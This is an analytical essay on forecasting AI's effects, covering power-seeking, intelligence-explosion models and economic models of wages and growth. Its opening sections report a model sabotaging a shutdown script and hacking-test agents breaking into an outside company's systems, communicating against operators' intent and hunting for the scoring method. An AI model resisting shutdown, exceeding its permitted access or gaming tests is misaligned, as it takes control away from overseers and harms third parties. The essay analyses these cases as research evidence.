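In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models some simple mathematics problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told o3 to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. This looks like a small example of what Omohundro argued, since a model that has been shut down cannot solve the remaining problems.

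Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation. The models may have been unsure whether the instruction to finish the problems or the instruction to allow the shutdown took priority. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tried clearer wording on more models and reported that resistance fell but did not always disappear. Confusion about instructions explains much of the behaviour, though perhaps not all of it.

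In August 2026 METR reported a more serious case, which happened outside such staged experiments. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents took part, and they exchanged messages although their operators had meant to keep them apart. METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to find out how the test would be scored.

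The agents behaved much like the chess machine, in that they had an apparently harmless goal, to do well on a test, and broke into other people's computers. But this behaviour has at least three possible explanations, which lead to different forecasts.

The agents may have reasoned from ends to means, as Omohundro predicted. More capable agents should then do the same whenever it would help them and they expect to get away with it. Alternatively, training may have taught them a habit of looking for the scoring system. If doing so had often earned rewards, the habit would grow whether or not an agent worked out why it was useful, and developers could reduce it by changing the rewards. Or the agents may have taken hacking too far because OpenAI had asked them to hack. Similar incidents would then be rare outside hacking tests.

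The nature of the test can't fully explain the cheating, because GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated in ordinary programming work. It is harder to tell whether the agents cheated through reasoning or habit, and both may have contributed. Researchers could investigate this by putting agents in situations where knowing how the test is scored would not help them. Agents that reason from ends to means should mostly stop looking for that information, while agents acting from habit should keep looking. METR's account of the agents' purpose fits either explanation. It is poor evidence for a general tendency to seek power, which would lead agents to gather money, computers or lasting access that the test did not call for.

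These cases make the weak claim hard to dispute, since agents have now done some of what Omohundro said they could do. The strong claim is about how often they would do it. Testing it requires knowing how many comparable agents had a similar opportunity and did not take it, which incident reports don't usually include. The hundreds of agents in one break-in also don't count as hundreds of independent observations, because they were in contact with one another.

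### From an agent's behaviour to an effect on society

The impact of agents depends partly on how people respond to them, so even a perfect prediction of the agents' behaviour would not be enough to predict it. A Markov decision process models a single agent and treats everybody else as part of an environment that responds to each action with fixed probabilities. Real people notice a break-in, repair the fault, sue the company responsible and change the law, and they may use their own AI agents to do so.

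One agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who will all accept whatever toppings anyone suggests, so every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents have reason to compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Turner and colleagues say that they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek power would take it from others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accordingly treats power-seeking and the disempowerment of humanity as separate premises in his argument for catastrophe.

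A theory of ideal agents bears only on how often agents attempt something harmful, and a forecaster would need to know much else to predict the impact. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents carry out a billion tasks a day and attempt a break-in during one task in a million, or 1,000 times a day. If defenders stop 99.9% of these attempts, about one a day succeeds. If one success in 10,000 disables something vital, such as a regional power grid, a disaster occurs about every 27 years. If defenders stop only 99%, a disaster occurs about every three years, although the agents behave exactly as before. The other figures depend on how many agents companies deploy, what systems they connect them to and how good the defenders are.

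## Self-improvement: from a philosophical argument to an equation

The invented figures for break-ins and disasters are based on the assumption that the agents' abilities stay the same. Those abilities would improve if AI systems took over AI research and each generation built a better one. A forecaster who expected AGI in a certain year would then have to expect superintelligence soon afterwards, and society might have months to adapt instead of decades. This claim began as a philosophical argument in the 1960s. Economists have since turned it into an equation and are now trying to measure its terms.

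### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good assumed without saying so that the process can repeat, with each machine designing its successor.

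An intelligence explosion doesn't follow just because each machine can design a better one. Suppose the first machine scores 200 on some scale of intelligence and its successors score 210, 215, 217.5 and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. The scores keep rising but never reach 220.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

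1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers qualified each line of his argument with "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing prevents the outcome, such as a war or a deliberate ban. He used "before long" to mean within centuries, so the argument does little to narrow down dates.

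He supported the second premise by arguing that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend. If engineers reach human-level AI by improving a program, they can usually improve it further. Human reproduction, by contrast, creates intelligent beings by a method that parents can't easily improve.

Chalmers supported the third premise with what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer and 10% better at designing, it can build a successor that is another 10% more intelligent. After 25 such steps, the latest machine is more than ten times as intelligent as the first. The thesis is false in the example that stops short of 220. Chalmers recognised diminishing returns as a possible obstacle, but he had no data to rule them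 out. The thesis also requires a scale on which "10% more intelligent" has a clear meaning, and researchers have not agreed on one.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad, who also criticised the power-seeking theorem, rejects the argument. He considers it an extraordinary claim that a machine's intelligence would grow faster and faster until it far exceeded ours, and he thinks its defenders have given too little evidence.

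One of Thorstad's objections is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up Moore's law came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Another is that research has bottlenecks. If programming were half of the work and AI did it instantly, research would go at most twice as fast. Physical constraints, such as the supply of electricity and the size of atoms in a chip, also limit growth. Finally, he observes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

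The point about chess depends on the rating scale. Under the Elo formula, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. The point about ideas is better supported, but the evidence for it comes from research by humans, whose numbers grow slowly. If AI did the research, each improvement in AI would also increase the number or quality of researchers. The outcome would then depend on whether research capacity grows faster than the problems get harder, and neither philosopher had the data to settle that.

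### The research equation

Researchers now apply to AI a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when the same performance takes half as much computation. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ determines how much faster progress becomes when more research is done at once. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, but if λ is lower, the pace less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how much harder progress becomes as A rises, so it quantifies Thorstad's objection about ideas.

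The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research. When research effort grows steadily, efficiency A eventually grows r times as fast. At r = 1.2, for example, ten doublings of cumulative research effort produce about twelve doublings of efficiency.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and every improvement speeds up the next one. If r is below 1, progress slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, the two cases look like this:

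| | λ = 1.2, so r = 1.2 | λ = 0.8, so r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | About 13% less | About 15% more |
| Time for ten doublings (a gain of about 1,000 times) | 5.8 times the first | 20 times the first |
| Time for unlimited doublings | 7.7 times the first | Unlimited |

The total time in the first case is finite because each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, and the series 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + ... adds up to about 7.7. If the first doubling took a year, the equation would predict infinitely efficient software in less than eight years.

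Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last, and an infinite series of doublings would take about 15 times as long as the first doubling.

Good and Chalmers wrote about machines that become more intelligent, whereas A measures how cheaply a machine of a given ability can run. Ord therefore calls the outcome a "labour explosion". A thousand times as many AI researchers of human ability might make discoveries very quickly, but they would not themselves be a superintelligence and would still have to find out how to build one. Ord treats the equation as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on increasing its own intelligence.

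### Why the doublings must end

Software can't become infinitely efficient, because any useful task takes some computation and a computer can perform only so many operations a second. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) accept that r must therefore eventually fall below 1, but they don't know how much progress is possible before then. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

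The time an AI needs to produce an improved successor, which Ord calls the generation time, also limits self-improvement. He shows that growth can't become infinite by any finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can take three months or more. If r is 1.2, as in the table, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the twelfth would take less than a month. To keep up that pace, a successor that took three months to train would have to be several doublings better than its predecessor. Developers can shorten the cycle by improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows by how much.

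These limits rule out infinite growth, but software might become a thousand or a million times as efficient as at the start before one takes effect. Ord adds that some equations produce growth faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity, so ruling out infinite growth doesn't imply that growth would be moderate.

### Published estimates of r

Estimates for older fields are mostly low. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a figure of about 0.32 for productivity in the whole American economy. In 2024, Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated returns in several areas of software and found a value of about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program whose developers record their tests of proposed changes.

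Estimates for AI itself are higher and less certain. Ho and Parker Whitfill compared the growth in efficiency in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing in each. Chan and colleagues report their central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide, and two of the three extend below 1:

- 0.73 to 2.09
- 0.38 to 2.71
- 1.07 to 3.21

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. They combined this range with their estimates of how much full automation would initially speed up research and how far software could improve. They gave about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year.

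Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for the three areas to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. They assume the first takes 4.5 months, so AI progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. This assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing else slows progress.

The value of 1.40 for λ is a reason for caution, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. In Jones's model, by contrast, researchers get in each other's way and λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, progress would not accelerate, though refitting the model to the data would probably change β too.

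The estimates also depend heavily on how one measures efficiency. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate r by dividing the growth of A by the growth of R, both on a logarithmic scale. They assume that efficiency and research effort each triple every year, so r is 1. But they also list other published estimates of efficiency growth, from 1.5 times a year for training small models to 10 times a year for all improvements combined. If research effort still triples every year, these give r = 0.4 and r = 2.1 respectively.

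Most of these studies measure how much computation it takes to train a model. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computation a trained model uses when it runs, and Chan and colleagues know of no evidence that the returns are similar in the two cases. Companies also acquired many more computers during the years covered by the data, so some of the measured software progress may be due to more hardware. This would make the estimates of r too high for a period in which the stock of computers stays fixed. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

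### Whether computers are the bottleneck

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more computers, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

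Whether they would depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, the measure that Demirer and colleagues applied to AI's output and human effort. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computers, perhaps by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power caps research output however many researchers there are, just as fixed human effort capped the output of finished software.

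In 2025 Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They got 2.58, which would mean computing power is no bottleneck. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean extra researchers are useless without extra computing power. More efficient software would not help in this case, because it benefits the experiments and the largest models equally.

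Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from small experiments, which is evidence for the higher estimate. But Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many improvements in AI methods, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring large gains only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where A is the level of the software, T is the computing power used for training, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Once A exceeds T, better software adds nothing until the company buys more computers. They also suggest a less discouraging explanation for the finding, which is that companies expected to have more computers every year, so they looked for methods that work well in large models. They might have found other methods if their supply of computers had been fixed.

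Other bottlenecks could limit AI to a short burst of progress instead of a lasting acceleration. Suppose that running an AI system takes two steps that need equal amounts of computation, and that AI researchers know how to improve only one of them. Even if they eliminated all the computation in that step, the system would be only twice as efficient. Training data could also become scarce. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can generate their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers, but in biology, checking an answer may require weeks in a laboratory.

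### AI's contribution to AI research in 2026

AI companies have automated a good deal of their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots until 2025, then began using agents that could edit entire files. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also tracks the share of its research and development that its model Claude carries out with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

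Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. The two findings are compatible because even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, so research would be only about 35% faster. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. Sarma and colleagues suggest the same level as a warning sign. If AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research, they advise planners to revise any scenario that puts AGI far in the future.

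AI may also be doing the easier part of AI research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the low branches. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Programmers had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work. Six AI models then tried to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 each to spend. They made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*.

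Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to contribute for progress to keep accelerating without any more people or computers. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires that

r × E₁ × E₂ > 1

E₁ is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and E₂ is the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. If AI did all the research and R rose in proportion to A, E₁ × E₂ would be 1, and the condition would again be r > 1.

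Capability is measured on an exponential scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests. On this scale E₂ is about 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 index points. With r = 1, E₁ must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional index point has to increase research effort by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each index point actually raises productivity by about 9%. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had given programmers no clearly measurable benefit, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 index points higher. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough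 to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

Small changes to the inputs can reverse this conclusion. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 19% a point, well above the threshold. If software efficiency rises tenfold a year rather than threefold, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to between 7% and 8%, so AI research would already have crossed it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, and human labour is only part of research effort. If labour accounts for a third of that effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by only about 3% a point. In a note for METR (2026), two of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

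Chan and colleagues also judge that AI research has not reached the threshold, but they take this from Cunningham and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent evidence. They add that newer systems are probably getting close to it. Chan and colleagues expect the effective workforce to grow enormously once AI systems can do expert research at what today's systems cost to run. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens for work that would take a person up to a day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

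### Faster research and its effects on society

Even a lasting acceleration in AI research might have limited effects elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI to improve software from the broad ones that raise economic output. Narrow abilities are enough to keep the feedback going. Software could therefore improve faster and faster, with breakthroughs in mathematics and programming, while AI made slow progress at work whose results are hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything, although a discovery made by a narrow system could also improve the broad abilities.

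The effects would also arrive at different speeds. Chan and colleagues give the example of an AI that helps people design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Faster research might therefore increase a danger before it increased the protection against it, even if AI were equally good at designing viruses and vaccines.

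### What outsiders can't measure

Measuring E₁, the response of research effort to AI capability, would do the most to settle whether AI is close to improving itself at an accelerating rate. Cunningham and colleagues call it the hardest part of the condition to measure. If researchers measured it with the number of computers held fixed, the result would include the effect of any shortage of computing power, so they would not have to resolve the dispute about substitution first.

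A company could measure how much a newer AI model speeds up its research by running a randomised trial. It would give some research teams an older model and others the newer one, with the same computers for experiments, and compare their progress. It could also study how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computers by asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or both. Outsiders can't do either, because they don't know how a company divides its research budget, and public tests of AI models use artificial problems that may not resemble the company's own.

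Cunningham and colleagues also propose an indirect method based on spending. They multiply the share of the research budget that goes to running AI researchers by an estimate of how much an increase in capability is worth compared with running more copies. Published data from 2023 imply that this estimate is between 0.15 and 0.3. For the product to reach the threshold of 0.15, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers if the estimate is 0.3, and practically all of it if the estimate is 0.15.

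No leading company has published that share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the starting figure, so the rise could have been from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. In September it published a chart of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents. According to Willison (2026), this rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to a new model. The chart shows that the share is rising quickly, but to calculate it, outsiders would also need to know what OpenAI spends on salaries and experiments.

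The overall pace of progress is no substitute for these figures. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that the feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration. Rapid progress can also have other causes, such as a large purchase of computers. Sarma and colleagues consider AI companies best placed to track how far they have automated their own research, and expect outsiders' indirect estimates to be far less reliable. But publishing such figures may help a company's competitors or attract regulators, so Sarma and colleagues think companies may need an industry agreement or government involvement before they measure and share them.

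## Economic models and the historical record

Faster AI research would affect most people through what they earn and what they can buy. Economists estimate these effects with causal models, in which they assume that AI can do certain work at a certain cost and derive the effects on output and wages. Their results range between a productivity gain too small to notice and an economy that doubles in less than three years. Most of this variation comes from differences in a few assumptions, above all about which work people will still do.

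### Multiplying four numbers

In a task model, the economy is a long list of tasks, such as answering a customer's question or welding a joint, and firms use AI for a task when it costs less than a worker. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, adds up the savings with a version of Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 1% of GDP and its cost falls by 10%, the whole economy becomes about 0.1% more productive. Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output that firms get from a given amount of labour and capital together. The calculation is a single multiplication:

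TFP gain over ten years = E × P × S × W

E is the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect, P is the share of those tasks in which using AI would be profitable, S is the average saving in labour costs, and W is labour's share of the tasks' cost. With Acemoglu's values, E × P × S × W = 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007, a gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, keep the formula and dispute the inputs. Changing them one at a time shows how much each one matters:

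| Inputs | E | P | S | W | TFP growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's values | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.07 |
| AI affects more tasks | 60% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.21 |
| AI also becomes cheaper | 60% | 50% | 27% | 57% | 0.46 |
| It also saves more per task | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Highest values they consider | 68% | 80% | 40% | 57% | 1.24 |

Acemoglu's 19.9% comes from research on which tasks language models could speed up substantially, while Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a comparison of AI with the abilities that jobs require. His 23% is the share of computer-vision tasks in which American firms would profit from AI at today's costs. Aghion and Bunel object that costs will fall. If they fall by 22% a year, as the price of computing recently has, the share rises to about 50% in ten years. His 27% is the average of two experiments, in which AI raised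 the productivity of customer-service staff by 14% and of analysts by 40%. Aghion and Bunel add an experiment with programmers, who gained 56%, and look at longer-term effects, which brings the average to about 40%.

Aghion and Bunel's point about costs is the strongest of the three, since a ten-year forecast with constant prices assumes that AI stops getting cheaper. Their other two changes are less consistent with each other. A count of tasks based on AI's abilities includes many where AI helps only slightly, so a forecaster who uses it should expect a smaller average saving, but Aghion and Bunel use a larger one. Savings on a task may also be lost before they reach the customer, as happened when developers wrote 180% more code but released only 30% more software.

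Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) shows that high exposure to AI need not bring a large gain. It estimates that AI could substantially affect 40% of GDP, twice Acemoglu's figure, but projects that the boost to productivity growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and that GDP in 2035 will be 1.5% higher than it would have been without AI. Haskel and Corrado call this method "task accounting" and report that estimates of AI's effect on labour productivity, most of which use it, range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year.

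### What the multiplication leaves out

Jones and Tonetti compared a task model with American history since 1950, and their results suggest that a ten-year calculation captures only the beginning of the gain from automation. In their model, a firm switches from workers to machines when both cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain builds up later because machines improve faster than people. They estimate that the difference was at least 3 percentage points a year. A 3-point gap compounds to 34% after ten years and 143% after thirty.

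Acemoglu's formula also leaves out discovery. If AI helps people find new medicines or materials, productivity can keep rising after every firm has adopted AI, whereas savings on existing tasks raise growth only until adoption is complete. Aghion and Bunel therefore regard their estimate as a lower bound in this respect. They also warn that growth could fall below the estimate, because a few large firms control the data and computing power that new competitors would need. They attribute part of the slowdown in growth after 2005 to the dominance of such firms.

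A forecaster can't extend Acemoglu's calculation to AGI by putting in larger numbers, because the formula rests on Hulten's theorem, which is an approximation for small changes. Suppose that AI could do every task at no cost, so that E, P and S were all 100%. The formula would give a gain of 57% in ten years, which is labour's share of costs, because it counts only the savings on present wages. But firms with free labour would also build more factories and put free workers in them, and the formula has no term for that.

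### Korinek and Suh: wages and the tail of hard tasks

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the case that the formula can't handle. It defines AGI as AI that can perform all tasks humans can, which is a stricter definition than AI that can do most economically valuable work. The model splits jobs into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or noticing that a student looks puzzled, and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing power grows, machines can do tasks higher up the ranking. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one is a poor replacement for doing another.

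With a fixed stock of machines, automation first raises wages and then lowers them. At the start it makes the economy more productive, and the remaining human tasks become more valuable. Later, displaced workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Workers lose their scarcity altogether when

share of tasks automated = K / (K + L)

where K is capital and L is labour, each measured in units that do the same amount of work. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this happens when machines do 10/11 of the tasks, or 91%. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages climb steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks and then drop by about 85%, while people are still doing work that no machine can do. A forecaster who saw wages rising during automation could not infer that they would go on rising.

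Machines don't stay fixed in number, because investors build more when machines can do more, and each new machine makes the remaining human work scarcer again. Wages depend on a race between automation and investment, and the outcome depends on the tail of the ranking, which holds the hardest tasks. If the tail has no end, some work always remains for people, but the tail must also be thick enough that machines don't get through it too quickly. Korinek and Suh show that wages keep growing as long as the share of human-only tasks shrinks more slowly than the stock of capital can grow in the long run. In their simulations that limit is

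(A − ρ − δ) / η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 18% a year

Here A is the yearly output of a unit of capital once machines can do everything, ρ measures households' impatience, δ is the rate at which machines wear out, and η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. Putting these values into their formulas gives the following long-run growth in wages:

| Yearly fall in the share of tasks only people can do | Yearly growth in wages |
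|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| More than 18% | None, after a fall to the return on capital |

If the human brain sets an upper limit on how hard a task can be, machines eventually do every task, and wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate this with full automation after 20 years and after 5. In both cases, wages fall before automation is complete, and output ends up growing at 18% a year. In the faster case, wages fall after about three years. In another simulation, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse there too, but begin to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

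The 18% is an illustration, not a forecast. It follows from the assumption that a unit of capital yields half its value in output every year. If capital yielded 30%, growth would be 8%. Whether wages rise or fall also depends on what else the model includes. When Korinek and Suh add a scarce input that nobody can produce, such as minerals, and give it a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years and then fall, even though there are always some tasks left that only humans can do. When they instead let AI automate research as well as other work, productivity rises so fast that wages eventually grow again. They don't combine the two effects in one model, so their results don't show which would prevail.

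### Restrepo: wages at the price of computing power

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers what happens in the long run if AI can in principle do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless there is more of it, or unless its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy and growing food. Work is supplementary if growth can continue without it. This may be true of live performance, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics.

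He then proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, because people are limited in number. If people alone produced energy, ever more computing power would be of little use without more energy, so it would be worthwhile to use some of that computing power to produce energy. Supplementary work may stay with people forever, but only because automating it isn't worth the cost.

From then on, the value of the computing power that could replace a worker sets a ceiling on the worker's wage. If the computing power an AI needs to do an hour of accounting could otherwise produce goods worth $30, no employer would pay an accountant more than $30 an hour. People in supplementary jobs earn less than the ceiling for their work, since firms would otherwise automate it. Wages therefore stay positive but stop rising with output, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

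Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains can perform about 10²⁶, or 100,000 times as many as the computers. The world's computing power grew a thousandfold from 1980 to 2007, and at that pace it would take 45 years to match the brains' total. If AI used computing power more efficiently than the brain, it would need less of it and the wait would be shorter.

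Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. His argument is that a representative group of workers could always withdraw into a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce, so they would stay in the AGI economy only if they earned at least as much there. This result is compatible with the collapse in wages that Korinek and Suh found, because the two models start from different economies. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power, where labour is the only input. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall to the level that workers would earn without any machines. Today's workers have machines, and those who withdrew from the AGI economy would need to bring factories and land that could earn more inside it. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other inputs are scarce. Korinek and Suh's starting point is more relevant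 to present-day employees, who work with a great deal of capital that other people own.

Both the path of automation and its end point matter to workers. Wages move smoothly if computing power is the limiting factor, because firms then automate gradually. If software is the limiting factor, a new program can suddenly take over an occupation's last protected task, and wages in that occupation drop at once.

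### Explosive growth and its odds

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous maximum by more than 30%, about ten times the usual growth rate. They give three arguments that AGI could cause it.

One argument for accelerating growth rests on increasing returns. Today an economy can use its output to build more machines but not more workers. If AI could replace workers, the economy could expand all its inputs this way, and better technology would raise output further. Growth would then keep accelerating if the returns to research and the returns to capital added up to more than 1. One estimate puts the returns to research in the American economy at 0.32, so the returns to capital would have to exceed 0.68. That means doubling the number of machines and AI workers would have to raise output by more than about 60%, which is a modest requirement.

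Another argument works without any technological progress, but the AI must be cheap. Growth passes 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost from the price of computer chips and the brain's computing power. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, an AI worker costs about $15,000 and the economy has to invest 20% of its output, as many countries do. At 10¹⁶ operations, the AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything. The conclusion thus turns on a biological quantity that researchers know only to within a factor of ten or more. However, the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall would take a little over eight years.

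The remaining argument allows people to keep some of the work. If AI supplied unlimited amounts of every automated task, and a fraction f of tasks stayed human, output would rise by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly the tasks replace each other. With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, output rises a hundredfold. Growth averages 30% a year if this takes about 17 years, and 17% if it takes 30. This looks much more optimistic than the earlier calculation in which unlimited code raised finished software by only 26%. With the same elasticity as in that example and half the tasks automated, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives 152%, because they let the people whose tasks AI takes over move to the tasks that remain. Whether a programmer can become a nurse, and how soon, therefore matters as much as what AI can do. They also concede that unlimited AI labour is unrealistic.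 If AI supplied only nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold.

Erdil and Besiroglu examine at most length the objection that regulation would prevent explosive growth. Governments could restrict the training of large models or bar AI from courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the restrictions would have to last for decades and cover most of the world, while the profits from breaking them would be enormous. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting exports of machinery, but smugglers defeated both measures. The English case shows that a country has difficulty keeping a technology from others, but it is weaker evidence about whether governments can limit a technology's use at home, and many governments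 have held back nuclear power for decades.

Critics also point to limits on land and energy, which an economy can't multiply as easily as software. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that such critics rarely calculate how soon these limits would take effect. Korinek and Suh's simulation with minerals is one attempt, although the share of income it assigns to minerals is illustrative.

Growth in output would also not necessarily make people better off. Doubling the population can double output without making anybody richer, and a billion AI workers who produced mainly for each other would not benefit people. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's wealthiest residents would multiply GDP without new technology.

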